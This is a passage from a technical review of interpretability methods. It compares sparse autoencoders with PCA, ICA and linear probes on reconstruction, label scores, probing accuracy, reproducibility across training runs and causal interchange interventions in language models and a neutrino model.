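A dictionary used to suggest hypotheses should at least describe activations well. It should reconstruct them from a few parts, the parts should have readable labels, and some should match concepts people already have names for. SAEs clearly beat PCA at reconstructing activations. Their advantage on labels is harder to interpret, and simple baselines often match or beat them at predicting concepts.

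### Reconstruction with 64 coefficients

PCA can reconstruct any activation perfectly if it keeps every component. Karvonen and colleagues' PCA baseline in *SAEBench* does this, so it has no reconstruction error but needs about as many coefficients per token as the activation has dimensions. Delisle and Tan made the comparison more informative by limiting each method to 64 coefficients. They fitted PCA to one million activations from each of nine language models and tested all methods on 100,000. They scored each method by content FVU, the share of the variance outside PC1 that a reconstruction misses.

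The simplest PCA baseline keeps the same 64 components, PC2 to PC65, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B it has a content FVU of 0.69, compared with 0.25 for a TopK SAE. But the SAE can choose a different 64 latents for each token, so Delisle and Tan added a second baseline that keeps whichever 64 components have the largest coefficients on the current token. Because principal components are perpendicular, the squared error of keeping a set $S$ is

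$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_{i \notin S} c_i^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the coefficient of component $i$. Keeping the largest coefficients therefore gives the lowest error that any 64 components could achieve for that token.

| Model | Same 64 components | 64 components chosen per token | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
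| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Choosing components per token closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the first baseline and the SAE in GPT-2, but only about a quarter in Llama. The SAE had the lowest error in all nine models, even though the conditions slightly favoured PCA. The SAE had to use some of its 64 latents for PC1, which the baselines did not have to represent, and its coefficients can't be negative.

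The rest of the gap comes from the directions themselves. Llama's SAE has 16,384 directions, four times as many as PCA, so under superposition many more features can each have their own.

A larger dictionary makes each description longer, because it takes more information to specify which latents are active. Specifying 64 active latents out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits, compared with about 470 bits for 64 out of 4,095 principal components. If each coefficient takes 8 bits, the difference would be enough to describe about nine more principal components. These would be smaller than the 64 already chosen, so they could lower PCA's content FVU in Llama from 0.59 to 0.53 at best. The longer description therefore accounts for only a small part of the SAE's advantage.

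Size alone doesn't explain the advantage either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and fixed the decoder directions of some at random values. With about 160 latents active per token, one type of SAE explained 58 per cent of the variance using random directions and 85 per cent using learned ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs that reconstruct well have found the right directions. They built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE all explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent.

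### The 2023 comparison of readable labels

Cunningham and colleagues made an early comparison of how easy the directions are to describe in words. They used OpenAI's original version of the automated scoring described earlier, in which a language model predicts a direction's activations from a written description. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

One latent, described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description was no help.

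Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions each from an SAE, PCA, ICA, the residual stream's own coordinates and a random set. The SAE latents scored far higher in early layers, but they were about level with ICA by layer 4 and barely ahead in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs may work less well in late layers, or that late latents may be harder to describe from their inputs because they are best explained by their effect on the output. The ICA baseline was weaker than it could have been because it used an implementation that Liu and Han later improved.

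PCA is at a disadvantage on this kind of test because a principal component usually has a nonzero value on every token, and a short description can't predict all of those values. In the earlier two-feature example, PC1 responds equally to two unrelated properties, so a description of either one would miss half of the cases. A component that contains information about several features can therefore score low because it mixes them.

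### What later tests showed about label scores

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much a good score depends on what an SAE has learned. They used a newer version of the procedure, in which the predicting model predicts only whether a latent is active in each of 100 passages, half of which activate it. Ordinary SAE latents averaged 0.90. In a control SAE, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and its latents averaged 0.88.

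That control is only partly random. A direction that meets the limit can still gain a learned component of length 0.6, enough for a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature's direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The label score also depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and the control did not restrict the encoder's training.

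Fixing the encoder at random values is a stricter test, because training can then change only the threshold above which each latent becomes active. About 30 per cent of these latents still scored above 0.7. A high threshold probably helps by itself, because the few passages that exceed it on a random direction may have something obvious in common. In the 2023 comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set no such threshold for the random directions and only replaced negative values with zero, which would typically leave each direction active on a large share of tokens. Some of the SAE's early advantage may therefore have come from its latents being active rarely.

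Scores also depend on the passages and models used in the test. Delisle and Tan added harder negative examples, in which the latent was inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction was active. For randomly chosen latents in Gemma-2-2B, the probability of ranking an active passage above an inactive one fell from 0.83 to 0.71. For the 100 top-ranked latents in GPT-2, this probability was 0.47 when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model tested them, and 0.67 with the roles reversed. Many descriptions evidently identify a general topic without distinguishing the latent from its neighbours.

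Some automatic labels for latents are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of 113 classification tasks, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly but had been automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Random noise does not explain these problems. When Chanin scored the same SAE five times, the average label score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. But Chanin could not check label scores against known features, because the study's artificial activations had no text to describe.

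### Sparse probing with PCA, ICA and SAEs

Sparse probing uses concepts that people have already labelled, so it doesn't need written descriptions. Liu and Han applied the test from *SAEBench* to GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, at two layers each. PCA and ICA components can take negative values, so they split each one into a positive and a negative side that the classifier could use separately.

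ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. It also beat a less compute-intensive dictionary method called ITDA and, on one layer of Gemma, the smaller versions of an SAE designed to work at several sizes. Its advantage over PCA is evidence that choosing directions by non-Gaussianity works better than choosing them by variance.

The gap between PCA and ICA appears because the classifier can use only a few components, and ICA concentrates more of the relevant information in each one. Both methods give a complete set of axes for nearly the same space, so a linear classifier that could use every component should perform about equally well with either.

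SAEs have a different advantage in that they offer many more candidates. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues measured this effect by classifying each concept with its single best latent. With about 225 latents active per token, accuracy was 0.70 for an ordinary SAE, 0.70 with random decoder directions and 0.65 with a random encoder. Random decoder directions make no difference because the classifier never uses them. The random encoder result is more important because it suggests that three quarters of the ordinary SAE's improvement over guessing, which scores 0.50, needs no learned encoder directions.

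### One principal component or two latents

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) compared a single principal component with individual latents. The model is a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from light pulses in the IceCube detector at the South Pole. The detector marks some pulses as auxiliary, meaning that it did not record them in full and they are more likely to be noise. The transformer summarises each event in 256 numbers, and the researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries.

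One latent was active on bright events with few auxiliary pulses, and another on events made up mostly of auxiliary pulses. The first latent ranked a bright, clean event above a dim, auxiliary one 91 per cent of the time. This fell to 79 per cent among events with similar pulse counts, total charge and direction. PC10 captured a similar pattern, but combined the two properties in one direction.

The SAE's description is easier to use because an analyst can examine each kind of event separately. However, the two properties are nearly opposites, so a single axis can represent them with its positive and negative ends. Splitting PC10 by sign, as Liu and Han do with their components, might have recovered some of the same distinction. The separation was also not fully reliable, since only one of four SAEs trained with different random seeds had an auxiliary latent that passed the validation tests.

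The SAE also missed some information in the activations. A linear classifier trained on all 256 numbers could identify events with large direction errors, with an AUC of 0.925. AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. However, no single latent passed the validation tests for this property.

### Concept detection against simple baselines

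Larger comparisons on language models have mostly favoured methods that use labelled examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a direction can detect a given concept in a text. The concepts came from the automatic labels of public SAEs, with 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. Some negative examples were made deliberately difficult by using a related word in a different sense. Each concept had 144 training examples.

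| Method | How it chooses a direction or classifier | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Classifier trained on labelled activations | 0.940 |
| SAE, chosen with labels | Latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | Classifier trained on word counts, without activations | 0.914 |
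| SAE, chosen by description | Latent whose automatic label supplied the concept | 0.695 |
| PCA | PC1 of activations from texts with the concept | 0.652 |

PCA's poor result is to be expected, because centring the positive examples removes what they have in common, and PC1 then captures how they differ. Wu and colleagues got similar results when they included the negative examples, probably because the concept was still not the largest source of variation. This baseline uses only one component, so it doesn't show how well a classifier could do with several.

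Most of the SAE's deficit comes from picking the wrong latent. Its score rises from 0.695 to 0.917 when labelled examples guide the choice, so the dictionary usually contains a good detector that the automatic descriptions failed to identify. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain some of the result. But if finding the right latent takes labelled examples, the SAE loses much of its advantage over a difference in means, which is simpler and scores slightly higher. Vocabulary alone also solves most of the task, as the bag-of-words result shows, so a high score here is weak evidence that a direction represents an abstract concept.

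Kantamneni and colleagues used more varied data, including news headlines, grammar judgements and facts about historical figures. They compared SAE classifiers with five baselines on Gemma-2-9B: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network. They imagined a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAEs to the list improved results on new data, rather than counting which method won most often.

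With enough balanced data, a researcher who had SAEs as an additional option would choose them on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would be slightly lower than without that option. SAEs also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison with mislabelled training data, logistic regression did at least as well as SAEs.

SAEs also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French.

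Weak baselines can make SAEs look better than they are. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also let SAE classifiers use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. SAEs then won 19.6 per cent of the time against baselines that used only the last token. When the baselines could use the whole prompt too, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as general-purpose classifiers, but weaker evidence against using them to describe activations. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a small advantage, because an ordinary linear probe can already learn any direction it needs. A latent can also be useful when the labels are unreliable. In a standard set of grammar judgements, one latent, whose direction had not been fitted to the labels, identified mislabelled sentences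 considerably better than a probe trained on the faulty labels. Logistic regression could also reveal that the labels were faulty.

### How much the probing scores can settle

According to Chanin's audit, two single scores on the standard test with one latent have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is large enough to interpret. The drop from 0.70 to 0.65 with a random encoder exceeds this threshold, but a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two methods could easily be noise. A version of the test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets lowers the threshold to 0.004, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the metrics.

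On artificial activations, SAEs with more accurate decoder directions mostly got higher probing scores, but an SAE could score almost perfectly with noticeably inaccurate directions. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between an SAE's decoder directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Very similar SAEs are even harder to rank. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each, and a different variant scored highest on the standard one-latent test for each seed. All of these checks compared SAEs with other SAEs, so they don't establish that when ICA scores higher than PCA, or an SAE scores higher than ICA, the method with the higher score has directions closer to the network's features.

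### Why a predictive direction may go unused

A probe tests whether the value along some direction predicts a label. Even a direction that predicts the label perfectly may have no effect on the output, because later layers may not use it, as with the high-variance coordinate in the earlier example.

A latent can predict a label well because the label is correlated with something else. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that data set, the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The latent may well represent punctuation, but its score is not evidence that the model represents who wrote the text.

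A direction can also represent what its label says and still hardly affect a particular output. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set the latent for bright, clean events to zero, the average error of the predicted neutrino directions changed by 0.034 degrees. The change was 0.024 degrees when they removed unrelated latents that were active equally often. Replacing the whole activation with its average moved the predictions by 56.4 degrees. Other latents could have supplied the same information, so they also removed all 194 latents that became less active as the share of auxiliary pulses rose, leaving out one that mainly tracked brightness. The predictions again hardly changed.

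The same latent did affect a second output, which the researchers trained on the same activations to estimate the size of the direction error. The activations therefore contained the information, but the part of the model that predicts direction barely used it.

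## Whether the directions recur when training is repeated

An SAE starts from random weights, so an analyst can retrain it on the same activations with a different random seed and check which directions recur. If a direction appears in only one run, the starting weights helped determine it, so it is weak evidence about the network, even if its label is convincing.

Recurrence is only a minimum requirement, though. Every run uses the same objective and the same data, so a bias in either will also recur. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, a sparse dictionary would favour "red square" in every run, although no later layer uses that combination. PCA is the extreme case because it has no random seed and returns the same components from the same data every time, whether or not the network uses them.

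### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no fixed order, so the analyst first has to find each latent's counterpart in the other dictionary. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between decoder directions. If $d_i$ is a direction in the first dictionary and $d'_j$ are those in the second, the best match for latent $i$ has similarity

$$s_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}.$$

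Researchers commonly count a latent as recurring if $s_i$ is at least 0.7, which is far above chance. In Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08. However, two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart. If two latents are noisy copies of one true direction, with unrelated errors and the same cosine $c$ to that direction, their cosine with each other is $c^2$. Two such latents at the threshold would each have a cosine of about 0.84 with the true direction.

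A dominant PC1 can also make unrelated latents look alike. If two latents both have a squared cosine of 0.7 with PC1 and their remaining components are perpendicular, their cosine with each other is 0.7. Delisle and Tan checked for this by matching latents as usual, then removing PC1 from both directions in each pair and comparing what remained. For the 50 top-ranked latents of a GPT-2 SAE with a moderate L1 penalty, the average cosine fell from 0.66 to 0.46. The share of latents with a cosine above 0.7 stayed at 50 per cent, so in this case PC1 inflated the average similarity but created few false matches.

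### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent of them. Two smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent, although they had seen the same text in the same order.

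Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, but the latent paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10.

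In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how likely each latent is to recur. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent. The average latent recurred in about 75 per cent of runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies used different models and dictionaries, and Gerasimov and colleagues matched only decoder directions.

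The sparsity rule made a large difference. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2, including those for JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Sparsity rule | Active latents | Variance explained (%) | Unstable (%) | Stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6 | 0.6 | 76.4 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 5.3 | 61.9 |
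| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.8 | 52.2 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 3.4 | 62.0 |

The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible dictionaries, but needed nearly three times as many active latents as TopK to explain about 86 per cent of the variance. Reproducibility doesn't show that the directions are right, because an objective can lead every run to the same wrong ones. JumpReLU is more reproducible than TopK on GPT-2, but TopK recovered far more of the known features on the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues built. This comparison is only suggestive because the data sets are very different.

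PCA can help with reproducibility. Removing the first principal component made the top-ranked latents recur across training runs but did little for the dictionary as a whole. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a loss that gives more weight to errors along weak principal components, similar to computing the error in whitened space. Increasing this weight could reduce the share of unstable latents, but reconstruction became substantially worse.

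### Unstable latents and the subspaces they span

In GPT-2, stable latents were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. Labels for unstable latents more often described spelling, such as words containing a certain string of letters, while labels for stable ones more often described phrases. Setting stable latents to zero worsened reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than setting four times as many unstable ones to zero.

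Unstable latents may reflect real structure rather than noise. Korznikov and colleagues showed on artificial data that SAEs find common features more easily, so a rare but real feature may fail to recur. Different runs may also find the same subspace but learn different directions within it.

To test this, an analyst can compare subspaces instead of single directions. Let the columns of $A$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning a $p$-dimensional subspace from one run, and let $B$ do the same for a $q$-dimensional subspace from another. One measure of overlap, which Delisle and Tan use, is

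$$O(A, B) = \frac{\|A^\top B\|_F^2}{\min(p, q)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random subspaces in $d$ dimensions, its expected value is $\max(p,q)/d$.

Suppose one run finds three latents along the first three coordinate axes, and another finds

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2)$$

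in the same three coordinates. Every cosine between the two sets is either 0.67 or −0.33, so none of the latents recurs at a threshold of 0.7. But the nine squared cosines add up to 3, and dividing by 3 gives an overlap of 1. The two runs have found exactly the same subspace. In 2,304 dimensions, the expected overlap by chance would be 0.001.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a related measure. They calculated how much of a second run's unstable latents lay within the span of the leading directions of the first run's unstable latents, and found that these directions captured nearly as much as the second run's own leading directions did. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the unstable latents had an effective rank of 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would already capture about 60 per cent of any set of directions.

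In a second test, which is less affected by this problem, a classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions worked about as well on another run. The unstable latents therefore lie in a recognisable region of activation space, but the region is too broad to treat as one small feature.

Delisle and Tan report the overlap expected by chance for a different group, the latents most closely aligned with PC1. In GPT-2, where this group spans 455 dimensions, the overlap between runs was 0.68, against 0.59 by chance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where it spans 141 dimensions, the overlap was 0.36, against 0.04 by chance. The Qwen result is stronger evidence of shared structure, despite the lower overlap, because it exceeds chance by more.

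Gerasimov and colleagues also showed how unstable latents can arise from real features. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs agreed on the plane well above chance. This resembles the case of a plane without preferred axes, except that here the plane has true feature directions and the SAEs fail to identify them. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model has this cause.

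### When the data determine a principal component

The stability of a principal component depends on the sample of activations. Suppose the true covariance matrix has leading eigenvalues $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ with eigenvectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the sample covariance differs from it by a small error matrix $E$. To a first approximation, the estimated PC1 tilts towards PC2 by an angle of

$$\theta \approx \frac{v_2^\top E\, v_1}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}.$$

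For $N$ independent activations from a Gaussian distribution, the numerator has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2/N}$. The tilt therefore shrinks as the sample grows but becomes large when the two variances are close.

In Delisle and Tan's figures for Pythia-160M, PC1 explains 92.4 per cent of the variance after the seventh layer and PC2 explains 0.7 per cent. In the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, the shares are 5.0 and 4.4 per cent. With 1,000 independent activations, the formula gives a typical tilt of 0.16 degrees after the seventh layer and 14 degrees in the embeddings. Real errors are probably larger, because neighbouring tokens have related activations and a few extreme values can dominate the covariance.

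If PC1 tilts towards PC2, it rotates within the plane they span, and the plane stays the same. The plane changes only if one of them tilts towards PC3 or a later component. So if the first two variances are nearly equal but well above the third, the analyst should report only the plane, as with the circle of weekdays.

### More data and different data

A larger sample doesn't show whether the result depends on the choice of data or how the text was prepared. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1 explained 77 per cent of the variance when Delisle and Tan added the usual special token at the start of each text, and 9 per cent when they left it out. Repeated samples prepared in the same way would give nearly the same result, so an analyst has to try a different corpus or prepare the text differently to detect such effects.

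*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which an SAE trained on part of the data should find the same directions as one trained on all of it. Both runs must have the same objective and draw on the same distribution, there must be enough data, and training must reach the best solution. There must also be only one best solution, apart from the order of the latents, and more data can't guarantee this.

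Experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma-2-2B show that good reconstruction needs much less data than reproducible latents do. The SAEs were compared with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's rule for shared latents. With BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch instead of each token, the SAE shared 2 per cent of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. Even with the smallest amount of data, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did.

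Even these figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so matching indices suggest that the two SAEs started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their starting points. If that happened here, a shared start would make latents similar for reasons unrelated to the network. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, whose creators used one seed for every dictionary.

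Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Changing which activations the SAE sees violates the first of Ghosh and colleagues' conditions. When they selected activations to be as far apart as possible, the average length of the activations in the smallest sample rose by 29 per cent. SAEs trained on activations selected this way often got better label scores than those trained on randomly selected ones, but preserved the model's predictions less well.

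### Random networks and random dictionaries

Repeating the training doesn't show whether the structure comes from what the network has learned. To test this, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs for trained Pythia models with SAEs for copies with random weights. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

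The further control suggests that SAEs can get good label scores on random networks because these networks still give the same word a consistent starting vector. An SAE can therefore find latents for particular words even though the network has learned nothing. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, while in the random ones they stayed tied to one or a few. A good label score therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned structure, but the comparison doesn't show that a trained model's latents only detect particular words.

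Recurrence distinguishes a trained network from a randomly initialised one better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high label scores. The stable latents of the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on something the network acquired in training. This control cannot show that later layers use those latents, because training could make a property easy to find without the network relying on it.

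Korznikov and colleagues use random dictionaries to test the SAE rather than the network. The random dictionaries' good scores are evidence against the metrics, but they don't show that ordinary SAEs learn random directions, and the researchers don't present them as an overall judgment of SAEs.

Recurrence could distinguish a nearly random dictionary from a learned one. In the nearly random control, the learned part of each direction has a length of at most 0.6. If two runs with different seeds learned the same part, their latents would typically have a cosine of at most $0.6^2 = 0.36$, well below the threshold. With the same seed, a fixed random dictionary would recur perfectly, so the test is informative only if the runs start from independent random weights.

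## Whether intervening on the directions changes behaviour as predicted

A direction can recur in every training run without affecting the network's behaviour. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the activation along it and observe the output. The simplest edits, such as setting a latent to zero, test only whether the direction has some effect. An interchange intervention, which replaces the activation along the direction with its value from another input, is a stricter test because researchers have to predict the specific output it will produce.

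### Swapping the carry between two sums

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses addition as its example. Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, carrying a 1 if they total ten or more, and then adding the tens digits and the carry. The carry is then a causal variable, a quantity in a hypothesised algorithm that depends on earlier quantities and helps determine later ones.

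In 17 + 25 the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47 the carry is 0. If the algorithm works on 17 + 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, the ones digit is still 2, and the answer is 32. An interchange intervention makes the same swap inside the network:

1. Run the network on 30 + 47 and save the activation $h_c$ at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run it on 17 + 25 as far as the same place, where the activation is $h_b$.
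3. Replace the part of $h_b$ that supposedly represents the carry with the same part of $h_c$.
4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the answer is 32.

If the carry occupies a subspace spanned by perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $Q$, the third step produces

$$h' = h_b + QQ^\top (h_c - h_b).$$

Everything at right angles to that subspace keeps its value from 17 + 25.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of input pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. Mueller and colleagues leave out pairs in which the model gets either input wrong before the swap. A high score supports the algorithm, the location and the directions together, but a low score is harder to interpret because any of the three could be wrong.

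### Masks and distributed alignment search

To compare different sets of directions, Mueller and colleagues write the activation in one set of coordinates at a time. These can be the activation's own coordinates (which they call neurons), its principal components or the latents of an SAE. They then learn a mask $m$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, and mix the two inputs' coordinates:

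$$z' = (1 - m) \odot z_b + m \odot z_c,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient descent adjusts the mask so that the network gives the answers the algorithm predicts. During training the entries move towards 0 or 1, which leaves a list of coordinates to swap.

Only the mask depends on the algorithm's answers, so the comparison tests whether the coordinates from PCA or an SAE are better candidates than the neurons.

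SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so Mueller and colleagues add the reconstruction error from the original input back after the swap. Any information about the variable that the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore keeps its old value, which can lower the SAE's score even if the mask has picked the right latents.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the columns of $Q$ directly, using the same kind of training signal. It isn't limited to a list of existing axes, so Mueller and colleagues treat its score as a target for unsupervised methods. The analyst chooses the number of directions in advance. This was 16 for the carry and an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for facts about cities, or 288 in Gemma-2-2B. A high score for the city task therefore locates the fact in a fairly large subspace, not along a single direction.

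### Changing one fact about a city

The city task comes from the RAVEL test mentioned earlier and has three causal variables: a city's continent, country and language. Half of the prompts ask about the variable that the intervention targets, so the answer should change to match the other city. The other half ask about a different fact, so the answer should stay the same. The table gives the accuracy in per cent at each method's best layer.

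| What the intervention swaps | Gemma-2: continent | Gemma-2: language | Gemma-2: country | Llama-3.1: continent | Llama-3.1: language | Llama-3.1: country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 85 | 70 | 67 | 83 | 70 | 64 |
| Selected neurons | 71 | 58 | 65 | 80 | 64 | 59 |
| Selected principal components | 70 | 56 | 53 | 74 | 57 | 54 |
| Selected SAE latents | 72 | 59 | 56 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
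| Whole activation | 62 | 56 | 57 | 62 | 57 | 53 |

The test set has 1,000 examples, so a score near 70 has a standard error of about 1.5 points. For the continent in Gemma, the scores for neurons, principal components and latents are therefore too close to distinguish, and all are well below the score for DAS. In Llama, neurons scored higher than principal components on all three facts. For the country in Gemma, swapping the whole activation scored slightly higher than swapping selected components or latents, although a complete swap can't separate one fact from another.

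These results are evidence against using either method's directions as ready-made coordinates for a variable the analyst has already chosen. They are weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because of the handicap and because Mueller and colleagues used public dictionaries trained on general text.

### Multiple choice and the amount of data

PCA did worst on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, which had only about 100 training examples. Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that a model first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. They tested the same hypothesis on easy school science questions, which had about 2,250 training examples. The table gives accuracy for Gemma-2-2B averaged over layers.

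| Variable and task | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, colour questions | 84 | 57 | 73 | 95 |
| Letter, science questions | 82 | 78 | 70 | 88 |
| Position, colour questions | 63 | 52 | 51 | 77 |
| Position, science questions | 63 | 64 | 54 | 76 |

PCA falls far behind neurons on the colour questions but not on the science questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the small data set produced poor components, and the contrast between the two tasks supports this. $N$ activations can give at most $N - 1$ components with any variance, so a hundred examples cover only a small part of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A mask over those components can't swap anything outside them. Even with so few examples, PCA reached 96 per cent for the letter at its best layer.

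PCA had one clear advantage over SAEs, on the position of the correct option, where its best layer beat the best SAE layer by 9 to 16 points in both models and on both tasks. The position of an option matters in these prompts but rarely in ordinary text, so a dictionary trained on general text may have no suitable latents for it.

PCA also did about as well as neurons on indirect object identification in GPT-2. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. For example, the correct way to complete "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" is "Anna". Mueller and colleagues intervened on four attention heads that earlier work had linked to avoiding the repeated name. They tried to separate the signal for the repeated name's position from the signal for its identity. The score was the mean squared error in predicting how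 strongly GPT-2 favours the correct name over the repeated one, measured as a difference in logits.

For position, the errors were 2.20 with DAS, 2.22 with neurons and 2.24 with principal components. For identity, they were 2.08, 2.35 and 2.33. These all correspond to typical errors of about 1.5 logits. The algorithm predicts a change of 4.0 when the position signal flips, but only 1.5 when the identity signal does. The predicted identity effect is therefore about the size of the typical error, so the evidence for a separate identity signal is weak.

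### Why the carry remained elusive

No method convincingly located the carry. In Gemma, the scores were at chance. In Llama, the best layers scored 65 per cent with DAS, 58 with neurons, 56 with principal components and 55 with SAE latents.

Even Llama's modest score may come from copying the tens digit of the answer rather than the carry. Some of the test pairs, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, share their tens digits and differ in the carry. The first sum is 92 but would be 82 without its carry, and 82 is also the second sum. Copying the tens digit of the second answer would therefore give the same result as copying the carry. Mueller and colleagues think the intervention copied the tens digit, because it failed on randomly chosen pairs.

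The original example can distinguish the two explanations, because copying the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 gives 32, while copying the tens digit of 77 gives 72. A good set of pairs has to include cases like this, where competing explanations predict different answers.

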